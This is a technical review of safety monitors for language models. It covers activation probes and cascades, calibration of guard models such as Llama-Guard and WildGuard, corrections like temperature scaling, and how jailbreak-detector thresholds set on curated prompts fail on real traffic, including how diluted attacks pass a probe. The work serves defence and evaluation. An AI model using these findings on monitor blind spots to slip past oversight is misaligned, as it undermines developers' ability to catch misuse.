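A cascade helps with a shift only if the shift makes the probe uncertain. In the diluted-attack example, the attention probe gave the long prompt a score of about −1.8, close to that of harmless code. Unless the lower threshold were below that, the prompt would pass without reaching Flash. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it could send most long prompts to Flash, which would be expensive because long prompts cost the most to process.

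### Evidence since the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, but the error rates they give come from test sets, not live use. Google's later documents are less specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) mentions updated safeguards against cyber misuse, but doesn't mention probes or give the safeguards' error rates. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on runtime safeguards and how well they cover cybersecurity.

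According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report, the model has three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. One analyses the request and its context, another uses "internal components" to detect inputs that only seem harmless, and the last monitors the model's reasoning. The internal components could be activation probes, but the article does not say so.

Training and deployment can also differ in numerical precision and in how many prompts the hardware processes at once. Both slightly affect a model's activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes under different settings and found that this variation was harmless for probes that read prompts, so a developer can train such a probe under one group of settings and deploy it under another.

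The format of the input remains a harder problem. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) improved the detection of malicious inputs by following each input with an instruction to classify it and then reading the model's activations. The study tested every probe on a benchmark absent from the probe's training data. But all the benchmarks consist of chat-style prompts, and the paper describes any extension to multi-turn conversations, records of tool use or code-heavy inputs as conjecture.

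## Confidence scores of guard models on replies from different models

Google's cascade uses a probe's score to decide which prompts need a second check. If developers can read such a score as a probability, they can use it to estimate how many flags are correct. That estimate will be wrong if the scores no longer match how often flags are correct on text from an unfamiliar source.

### Calibration and ECE

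A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

Most guard models are language models that write their verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". To turn this into a probability, researchers take the model's raw scores for the two words, called logits, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

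p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe).

Confidence in the verdict is either p(unsafe) or 1 − p(unsafe), whichever is larger, so it is never below 50%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups N verdicts into bins by confidence. For each bin B_m, it compares the share of correct verdicts, acc(B_m), with the average confidence, conf(B_m):

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

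Here is an invented example with 1,000 verdicts and three bins:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 84% | 14 points | 9.8 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 12.3%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so the ECE equals the average confidence (90.6%) minus the overall accuracy (78.3%). Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so a classifier that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE higher than its error rate.

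A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If 0.04% of traffic is harmful, a classifier that labels everything safe with 99.96% confidence has an ECE of zero but catches no harmful traffic. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) says that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased and depends on how the researcher chooses the bins.

### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of calibration in guard models. It tested nine open guard models on twelve public datasets and measured calibration with 15 confidence bins. All nine models could classify replies, and six could also classify prompts.

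WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. The highest averages were 28.5% on prompts and 28.0% on replies. Most of the confidence scores from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard were above 90%, but the two Aegis models and MD-Judge were not generally overconfident. The three versions of Llama-Guard missed harmful text more often than they flagged harmless text, so their confident errors were usually "safe" verdicts.

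The averages hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data.

WildGuard also had an ECE of 34.9% on a set of jailbreak prompts, despite an F1 of 92.8%. Liu and colleagues present this as a warning about the reliability of a highly accurate model. Overconfidence can't fully explain the ECE, because an F1 of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most 13.4%, and the ECE of a model that was overconfident throughout can't exceed its error rate. Either WildGuard was underconfident about many verdicts it got right, or the F1 and the ECE come from different outputs of the model.

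### Replies from ten models

The jailbreak set also contains replies from many language models. Liu and colleagues grouped the replies by the model that wrote them and calculated each guard model's ECE on each of the ten largest groups. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last column covers the whole set, including replies outside those ten groups.

| Guard model | Llama 2 (69 replies) | Qwen (62) | Solar (45) | Starling (37) | Mean of ten groups | All replies together |
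|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 10.5 | 23.0 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 27.4 | 17.1 | 31.0 | 27.6 | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 23.6 | 17.4 | 28.3 | 36.3 | 27.6 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 17.0 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 13.1 |

The researchers suggest that guard models generalise poorly when their training replies come from a single source. Meta trained the Llama-Guard models on replies from internal versions of Llama, and Nvidia trained the Aegis models on replies from Mistral. WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers learned from replies by a wider range of models, and they had the three lowest means. However, the HarmBench classifiers had another advantage, because their developers had used the test set for validation.

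Familiarity with Llama 2's writing would explain why the first Llama-Guard did so much better on Llama 2's replies than on Solar's, but not why Llama-Guard3's ECE on Llama 2's replies was almost the same as its mean ECE.

Another explanation is that some models wrote more harmful replies than others. Suppose that a guard model misses half of all harmful replies, flags 5% of harmless ones, and always reports 95% confidence. If 20% of the replies are harmful, its accuracy is 86% and its ECE is 9%. If 80% are harmful, its accuracy falls to 59% and its ECE rises to 36%, even if the style of the replies is the same. Llama-Guard had similar error rates on four other sets of replies, where it missed 46% to 67% of the harmful ones and flagged 1% to 17% of the harmless ones.

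Liu and colleagues don't report how many replies from each model were harmful, but more than half of Solar's 45 replies must have been. One of the HarmBench classifiers had an F1 of 90.6% on them. Only two sets of counts produce that figure, and in both the classifier correctly flags at least 24 harmful replies. Llama 2's share was probably much lower. If Llama-Guard's confidence on Llama 2's 69 replies averaged 85% or more, its F1 of 44.4% and ECE of 10.5% mean that at most 21 of them were harmful.

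Results for stronger chat models also suggest that the content of a reply greatly affects calibration. Every guard model had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's replies to the same attacks. GPT-4 had refused, and clear refusals are easy to classify.

The groups are also very small. With 45 replies and an accuracy near 50%, the accuracy is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Small bins also raise ECE, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as errors in either direction. A perfectly calibrated guard model whose confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100% would have an expected ECE above 10% on 45 replies.

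This probably inflates the figures for Aegis-Guard-Permissive, whose mean ECE over the ten groups was more than twice its ECE on all replies together. Some of the difference could also come from real errors in opposite directions that cancel out when the groups are combined. Llama-Guard's two figures are nearly equal, so its overconfidence seems systematic.

Chance can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 10.5% and 49.4%, but differences in the models' shares of harmful replies could explain much of it. Researchers would need several hundred replies per model to the same prompts, with the same number of harmful replies from each model, to isolate the effect of authorship.

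### Why a monitor can appear overconfident

The simplest cause of overconfidence is that the logits are too far apart. Cross-entropy training rewards a larger gap even after the verdict is correct. A gap of 3 gives 95.3% confidence, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. If the guard model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar text but the gaps stay large, its confidence will be too high.

Extreme scores can also make it impossible to set a useful threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models for images and text, one of which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning model's scores were at zero or one 99.8% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

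A monitor can also appear overconfident because harm is much rarer in deployment than it was in training. Suppose that a score s was calibrated on data with base rate π, and that the base rate in deployment is π′. Under pure label shift, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability s′:

s′ / (1 − s′) = [s / (1 − s)] · [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Balanced training data have prior odds of 1, and traffic with a base rate of 0.04% has prior odds of 0.0004/0.9996, or about 0.0004. The corrected odds are therefore 9 × 0.0004 = 0.0036, which is a probability of about 0.4%. Higher scores fall less steeply:

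| Score calibrated on balanced data | Probability of harm at a base rate of 0.04% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% |
| 0.9 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 3.8% |
| 0.999 | 29% |
| 0.9999 | 80% |

The guard model's score is correct for balanced data, but the developer has applied it to traffic, where the base rate of harmful texts is different. Correcting the score requires only the base rates in training and in deployment, although the deployment rate is usually unknown and has to be estimated. The correction would be wrong if the harmless texts also differed between training and deployment, for example because the training set consisted mostly of borderline cases.

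A balanced test can also give a model a much higher or lower ECE than real traffic would. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured ECE separately on harmful and harmless items for six general-purpose language models used as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its ECE was 3.0% on harmful items, 73.0% on harmless ones, and 36.8% on the full balanced set. If almost all traffic were harmless and resembled those test items, its ECE would be close to 73%. OLMo-2-7B instead missed 54% of the harmful items, and its ECE would fall from 12.7% to about 6% on the same traffic.

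The third possible cause is a difference in policy. A guard model that is well calibrated under its own definition of harm can still be confidently wrong under another. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, which drew on benchmarks with much broader definitions.

Guard models can also confuse a reply's harmfulness with the prompt's. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) attached the same harmless reply to a harmless prompt and then to a harmful one, and asked guard models to classify only the reply. With the harmful prompt, the share of replies classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. If the labels treat a polite refusal as safe, these unsafe classifications are errors, even when the model is confident.

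### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects logits that are too far apart. The developer runs the guard model on a labelled validation set, then looks for the single number T that makes the labels most probable when T divides every logit:

p_T(unsafe) = σ((z_unsafe − z_safe) / T).

The developer then uses the same T for all new text. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. If the logits differ by 6, a T of 3 lowers the confidence from 99.8% to 88.1%.

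Dividing both logits by a positive T doesn't change which one is larger, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The order of the scores doesn't change either, so AUROC and the available trade-offs between recall and false positives are unaffected. A developer who uses another threshold has to convert it to keep the same verdicts. With a T of 3, for example, a threshold of 0.95 becomes about 0.73.

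Temperature scaling works well when the validation set resembles the test set. Hu fitted a temperature for each of six language models on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half. All six models had been overconfident, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, to between 3.5% and 11.8%.

The gains were much smaller when Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one dataset, XSTest, and used it on others. XSTest has 450 prompts, including many harmless ones with alarming words. The temperature fitted on it lowered the average ECE on replies for eight of the nine guard models, usually by only one to three percentage points. MD-Judge had not been overconfident, and its average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

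They then repeated the test for the three Llama-Guard models with 100 examples from the same source as one of the test sets. These are the ECEs, in percent:

| Text and temperature | Llama-Guard | Llama-Guard2 | Llama-Guard3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, no scaling | 28.6 | 26.8 | 20.5 |
| Prompts, fitted on XSTest | 26.0 | 26.0 | 20.4 |
| Prompts, fitted on similar data | 19.9 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| Replies, no scaling | 14.2 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
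| Replies, fitted on XSTest | 14.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Replies, fitted on similar data | 11.6 | 9.8 | 8.6 |

A hundred similar examples helped far more than 450 dissimilar ones, but the errors that remained were still large.

Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in base rate because it only divides the log-odds by a constant. Going from balanced data to a base rate of 0.04% requires subtracting about 7.8 from the log-odds of every score. A text with a score of 0.5 keeps that score at every temperature, although its corrected probability is 0.04%. Platt scaling fits both a multiplier and an offset, so it can also correct for the base rate if the developer has suitable labelled data.

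A single temperature also can't fix errors in opposite directions. One of the HarmBench classifiers got every Qwen reply right but had an ECE of 6.4% on them, so it must have been underconfident. Its ECE on Solar's replies was 25.0%. The temperature from XSTest reduced the Solar figure to 22.5% but raised the Qwen figure to 7.6%. If a new policy makes some confident verdicts wrong and leaves similar ones right, neither a temperature nor an offset can separate the wrong verdicts from the right ones.

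### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration estimates, without labelled data, how much the guard model is biased towards one verdict before it receives any real text. The developer gives the model its usual instructions with a content-free input, such as a single space, and records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". For each real text, the developer divides each of the model's two probabilities by the corresponding recorded one and rescales the results to add up to 1.

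Rescaling can reverse a verdict. Given a single space as input, WildGuard assigned 99.5% to "safe" and 0.5% to "unsafe". Suppose it gives a real prompt a 90% probability of being safe. Dividing the prompt's probabilities by those for the space gives 0.90/0.995 ≈ 0.90 for "safe" and 0.10/0.005 = 20 for "unsafe". Scaled to sum to 1, these give the prompt a 96% probability of being unsafe.

Liu and colleagues also tested batch calibration, which replaces the blank input with the guard model's average output over a batch of unlabelled texts. The table shows ECE in percent, averaged over the guard models. The jailbreak column covers prompts only.

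| Correction | Prompts, six guard models | Replies, nine guard models | Jailbreak prompts, six guard models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 21.3 | 50.8 |
| Temperature fitted on XSTest | 20.5 | 19.8 | 49.1 |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5 | 26.4 | 43.9 |
| Batch calibration | 25.7 | 21.4 | 54.2 |

Contextual calibration lowered calibration error on ordinary prompts for five of the six guard models, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points, but it raised WildGuard's so much that the average across all six rose slightly. The paper nevertheless calls the method impressively effective for prompts.

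WildGuard's results also show how the composition of a test set can make a correction look effective. Contextual calibration reduced WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% or less on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts, but raised it from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless. The correction shifted WildGuard's scores towards "unsafe", which is the correct label for every prompt in the two harmful-only sets. The same shift would cause many false alarms on real traffic.

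Batch calibration has a similar problem because it treats an average prediction that favors one label as bias. If almost everything in a batch is harmless, a good guard model should label nearly all of it "safe", and correcting for this would cause some false alarms.

### Guard models and probes in 2025 and 2026

Newer guard models are not clearly better calibrated than older ones. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models on seven datasets. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best average AUPRC, had an average ECE of 13.8%, and Llama Guard 4 had 12.7%. Two older models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, had 9.5% and 10.9%.

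LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, had the lowest average, 8.75%. It hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. Its score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, rather than a verdict predicted from the text. Converting this score directly into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a developer would still have to adjust for the base rate.

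The advantage over Llama Guard 3 is less than one percentage point, and the models also differ in training data and underlying language model. The paper also compares its method with ordinary verdict prediction using the same trained model, but reports only F1 and AUPRC for that test, not calibration.

ECE figures from different studies are hard to compare. For example, Lek and colleagues measured 7.7% for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, while Liu and colleagues had measured 14.5%.

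Dedicated guard models seem better calibrated than general-purpose language models. In Hu's comparison, four guard models had average expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 7.6% to 17.8% on balanced test sets, while the general-purpose models averaged 20.5%. The two best-calibrated guard models had trained on data that overlapped with some of the tests. Without the overlapping datasets, the average for guard models was about 13%.

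Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the least confident verdicts are the ones most likely to be wrong. Hu simulated a system that sends human reviewers the half of the items with the lowest confidence scores. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate on the remaining items fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo-2-7B, which had a lower expected calibration error, the rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

The high-stakes probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's text usually gave scores that were too low. Texts with a given score were high-stakes more often than the score implied, at least according to GPT-4o's labels. Such a probe is underconfident when it flags a text but overconfident when it doesn't. Among the six test sets, calibration was worst on the social media posts and the doctor–patient conversations, though the set of conversations is so small that its result may be due to chance.

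A probe's scores can also shift when a developer updates the monitored model but not the probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that checking whether the probe still ranked texts correctly missed most of the damaging updates. Measuring its false-positive rate at the deployed threshold on a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most of them.

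### CorrectGuard

Some developers can't check calibration on their own traffic, because privacy rules prevent anyone from reading it or because the guard model is a commercial service that returns only a verdict. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, propose training a separate "correctness model" to estimate the probability that each verdict is right:

c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ),

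where x is the text, ŷ is the guard model's verdict and y is the true label.

The researchers created training data by running a guard model on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless text, and recording which verdicts were correct. In each run, they trained the correctness model on 12 datasets and tested it on the one left out, to imitate the move from public data to unfamiliar traffic. They repeated this for three guard models, whose verdicts were correct between 58% and 69% of the time.

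The best-calibrated correctness model was based on Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, and had an ECE of 20.6% when judging the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Always assuming the guard model was right would give an ECE of 30.7%, equal to the guard model's error rate. The other correctness models had ECEs of up to 35.4%.

The correctness models did better at ranking. Phi-4 gave a correct verdict from gpt-oss-safeguard a higher score than an incorrect one 78% of the time. Using the best correctness model for each guard model, a developer could accept the highest-scoring 24% to 36% of verdicts, depending on the guard model, with at most 10% of them wrong, and send the rest to a stronger classifier.

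Differences in the base rate of harmful text probably explain part of the poor calibration. Some of the 13 datasets contain only harmful text and one contains only harmless text, so a guard model that often misses harm but rarely raises false alarms will have very different error rates on them. A correctness model trained on 12 of the datasets has no labels from the held-out one with which to estimate the guard model's error rate there.

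Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against reading the scores as estimates of accuracy in production. They recommend choosing a cut-off by measuring how many accepted verdicts are wrong, which again requires labelled data that resemble production traffic.

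## Moving an alarm threshold from curated prompts to real traffic

An alarm threshold works as intended only on text like the text used to choose it, and a developer about to launch a classifier may have only curated prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how a threshold set on such prompts performs on prompts from real users.

### False-positive rates on real users' prompts

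The researchers tested four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of harmless and malicious reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect uses the model's hidden states, and the fourth detector is a linear probe. For comparison, they included a simple filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. Each detector ran on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

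To target an FPR of α, they scored a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores. They used a target of 5% and 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, so about ten of the 200 scored above the threshold. They then applied the same threshold to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat. The table gives the FPRs as percentages, with ToxicChat first and WildChat second.

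| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 19.8 / 23.2 | 12.4 / 17.4 | 16.6 / 25.6 | 16.4 / 15.2 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 / 9.6 | 11.0 / 18.6 | 30.4 / 28.6 | 26.0 / 25.8 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 / 10.0 | 6.8 / 5.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 | 9.8 / 12.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2 / 15.6 | 12.2 / 16.4 | 13.8 / 16.6 | 17.4 / 16.4 |

MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. Nineteen of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target on each dataset.

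A threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise, and the researchers calculate that chance alone could plausibly raise the false positive rate (FPR) to about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 FPRs on ToxicChat were higher than that. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat instead, its FPR was lower, so the size of the calibration set doesn't explain the excess. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

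A threshold set on Dolly prompts is too low for real traffic because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because Dolly also supplied some of their harmless reference or training examples. But the perplexity filter has no such examples, and its FPR was also two to three times the target. Curated instructions seem unusually easy to recognise as harmless, even for a detector that never trained on them.

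Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar pattern with probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin trained each probe on 16 of 17 datasets of attacks and ordinary text, then tested it on the one left out. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate was 0.4% on Dolly, 2.0% and 4.9% on two other instruction sets, 7.6% on a collection of varied prompts, and 17.4% on emails from the energy company Enron. A developer who checked only Dolly would have underestimated the false positive rate on the emails by a factor of about 40.

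### Recall after correcting the threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 real users' prompts. This brought the false positive rates close to 5% but lowered recall. The linear probe's average recall over twelve families of jailbreaks dropped from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama 2, and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The detectors had achieved much of their earlier recall by flagging far more harmless prompts than the developer intended.

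A stricter target of 1% also changed which detector looked best. These are the results for Llama 3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Recall, 5% target | Recall, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

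MTK has the highest AUROC, but at the 1% target the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks. On Llama 2, even the perplexity filter (AUROC 0.574) caught more attacks at this target than MTK (0.935), 17.1% compared with 12.5%. The filter separates most attacks from harmless prompts poorly, but it gives a few attack families such extreme scores that it catches them at almost any threshold.

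The researchers warn against treating these results as a ranking of detectors, partly because they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models. The detectors also met the 1% target only approximately, with actual FPRs on the 500 test prompts ranging from 0.4% to 2.0% (two to ten prompts). These differences in FPR don't explain the probe's advantage on Llama 3, because its FPR there was slightly lower than MTK's.

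Small errors in the threshold can change recall a great deal. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of one attack family at an FPR of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%, because nearly all the attacks in that family had scores in a narrow band just below the stricter threshold. A developer who measured recall with a slightly misplaced threshold could conclude that the detector caught all of these attacks or very few of them.

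The source of the reference examples also affected which attacks MTK caught. The researchers replaced 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling one attack family, then reset the threshold. On Llama 3, recall on that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on the chosen family by 11.4 points and cut average recall on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones changed little on Llama 3. On Mistral, it lowered recall on the chosen family by 8.1 points, but average recall on the others fell only to 41.7%. Because the swap kept the reference set the same size, it isolates the effect of the set's content better than removing a source would.

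### Weighting examples to correct covariate shift

The simplest correction is to reset the threshold on real harmless prompts, but this requires labelling some of the real traffic. If the mix of texts has changed but the correct label for each text has not (covariate shift), a developer can instead reuse old labelled examples and give more weight to those that resemble the traffic.

Suppose that ℓ(x, y) is any quantity the developer wants to average over deployment traffic, such as the classifier's error on text x with label y. Its average is

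Σ p_deploy(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x, y) = Σ p_train(x) p(y|x) · [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] · ℓ(x, y).

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each example has the weight

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x).

Odunlami and colleagues used the same ratio in their bound on errors. Rewriting the average this way is valid only because p(y|x) is the same in both distributions.

To correct a threshold τ, the developer takes the old harmless examples, with scores s_i and weights w_i, and calculates

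FPR(τ) = Σ w_i · 1[s_i > τ] / Σ w_i,

where 1[s_i > τ] is 1 if the example scores above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The developer then raises τ until this weighted rate reaches the target. (Using only harmless examples multiplies every correct weight by the same constant, which cancels.)

Nobody knows p_deploy(x) or p_train(x) for a whole prompt, but the developer only needs their ratio. A second classifier can estimate it by learning to tell the two sources apart. The developer mixes n_train training texts with n_deploy unlabelled texts from the traffic, and trains the classifier to predict the probability d(x) that text x came from the traffic. By Bayes' rule,

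d(x) / (1 − d(x)) = n_deploy · p_deploy(x) / (n_train · p_train(x)),

so

w(x) = (n_train / n_deploy) · d(x) / (1 − d(x)).

With equal numbers of texts from each source, a text has a weight of 0.5 if the classifier gives it a one-in-three chance of coming from the traffic, and about 50 if the classifier gives it a 98% chance.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few examples can dominate it. The effective sample size measures this loss:

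n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

This is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same variance, assuming that the quantity varies equally across examples. Suppose that ten of 1,000 examples have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. Then

n_eff = (10 × 50 + 990 × 0.5)² / (10 × 50² + 990 × 0.5²) = 995² / 25,247.5 ≈ 39.

The ten heavy examples have half the total weight. If one of them scores above the threshold, the weighted FPR is at least 5%, so these 1,000 examples are of little use for setting a threshold at a 0.1% FPR.

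### When two sources barely overlap

The method fails when the second classifier can separate the sources almost perfectly. Nearly every training text then gets a weight close to zero, and the few exceptions get very large weights. Those large weights are also unreliable. With equal sample sizes, an estimate of d(x) = 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives 999, but distinguishing these two probabilities takes a lot of data.

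Safety datasets are often easy to tell apart. In Fomin's study, a classifier identified which dataset a text came from with 89.1% accuracy using Llama's activations, and 96.6% using a sparser encoding of them. Generated text can also be easy to distinguish from real text by its style, and weighting the generated examples cannot make up for the kinds of real text missing from them.

Fomin also tried to close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets by reweighting the training examples. Weighting each example by the inverse of its dataset's size lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 1.0 percentage point, and using the inverse square root lowered it by 0.5. These weights balance the datasets but do not estimate p_deploy(x)/p_train(x), so these results do not test importance weighting. Removing the directions in activation space that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by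 1.75 points, probably because those directions also carried information about harm. Domain-adversarial training, which OpenAI used in 2022, raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

A developer can make the sources overlap more by estimating the weights from a few features, such as length, language and topic, instead of the whole text. This makes the weights less extreme, but they correct only for differences in those features. For instance, weighting by length would not correct for generated prompts being more polite than real ones.

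### Estimating the base rate from alarms

Label shift leaves recall and FPR unchanged, so a threshold chosen for its FPR doesn't need to move. A threshold chosen for precision does.

Developers can estimate the base rate without labelling any traffic. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π, a monitor's total alarm rate is

a = rπ + f(1 − π) = f + (r − f)π,

which gives

π = (a − f) / (r − f).

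This is the two-class version of the method that Lipton and colleagues developed for label shift. If a monitor flags 0.14% of conversations and has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.10%, the estimated base rate is

π = (0.0014 − 0.0010) / (0.9 − 0.0010) ≈ 0.044%.

If the FPR is really 0.12%, the estimated base rate falls to 0.022%. At an FPR of 0.14%, the estimate is zero. Any higher FPR gives a negative base rate, which is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong.

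Errors in recall matter much less. If recall were 80% instead of 90%, the first estimate would rise only to 0.050%. Sampling error is also small. A million conversations at this alarm rate produce 1,400 alarms, with a standard error of about 37, so the developer would know the alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

The uncertainty in the base rate comes mainly from the FPR. If the developer measured the FPR on 10,000 harmless test prompts and got ten false alarms, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The base rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.10%. This range assumes that harmless prompts in the traffic are like those in the test. If the threshold was set on Dolly and the traffic is more like WildChat, the estimate would count the additional false alarms as harmful prompts.

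Once the developer has a base rate for the traffic, they can use the odds correction for confidence scores to convert the scores of a classifier trained on a balanced set into probabilities for that traffic. An error in the base rate causes a similar error in the corrected odds, because halving the base rate almost exactly halves those odds.

Adjusting the threshold to flag the same share of traffic as before can fail if the share of harmful prompts changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested a version of this method after updates to the monitored model. It measured the share of 1,000 unlabelled prompts that had scored above the old threshold, then chose a new threshold that flagged the same share. This worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the FPR fell to between 12% and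 31% of its target, and recall fell to between 20.5% and 32.0%. The monitor became more permissive because the number of alarms stayed fixed while the number of harmful prompts grew.

### Why concept shift needs fresh labels

Neither method works if the correct label for the same text has changed. Suppose the monitor above flags 140 of 100,000 conversations, and 36 of the flags are correct. Twenty of these 36 are requests for working exploits, which the customer then decides to allow because its users are penetration testers. The users keep sending exactly the same conversations.

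The monitor still raises 140 alarms, but only 16 are now correct, so precision falls from about 26% to 11%. It gives every text the same score as before. A classifier trained to tell old traffic from new would find no difference and give every example a weight of 1. The base-rate formula would still give 0.044%, although the share of traffic that counts as harmful has fallen by more than half.

This would happen with any method that uses only unlabelled text. The traffic is identical under the old policy and the new one, so the method must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. The developer also needs to know how labels depend on the text, p(y|x), and can learn this only from new labels or a substitute for them, such as a written policy that a reasoning guard model can apply.

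Collecting new labels can take little work if the policy change mostly affects flagged text, because reading the 140 alarms would reveal the drop in precision. It is much harder to discover that the monitor misses something a new policy forbids, because the affected conversations are spread among nearly 100,000 unflagged ones.

### The corrections tested on intent routing

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested several of these corrections on a different task, classifying user requests by intent. A gate accepted a prediction only if a reliability score was above a threshold. They set the threshold so that at least 90% of accepted predictions would be correct. Coverage is the share of requests whose predictions the gate accepted.

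In one set of tests, the researchers raised the share of requests that matched none of the known intents. In another, they kept the requests the same but turned some confident, correct predictions into errors, a form of concept shift.

| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no intent | Keep the old threshold | 0.753 | not given |
| 30% of requests fit no intent | Reweight with the true shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
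| 30% of requests fit no intent | Reweight with estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Concept shift, 5% severity | Reset the threshold with fresh labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Concept shift, 10% severity | Reset the threshold with fresh labels | none accepted | 0 |

Exact reweighting brought precision back above the target, but the gate then accepted fewer than half of the requests. Reweighting can show how unreliable a threshold has become, but it doesn't make the classifier better at separating right predictions from wrong ones, so the gate has to reject more requests to meet the target.

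The researchers could calculate exact weights only because they had created the shift themselves. The more realistic version estimated the shares with a classifier that compared old and new requests. This version accepted more predictions but missed the 90% target, so a developer who measures only how many predictions are accepted could mistake an error in the weights for an improvement.

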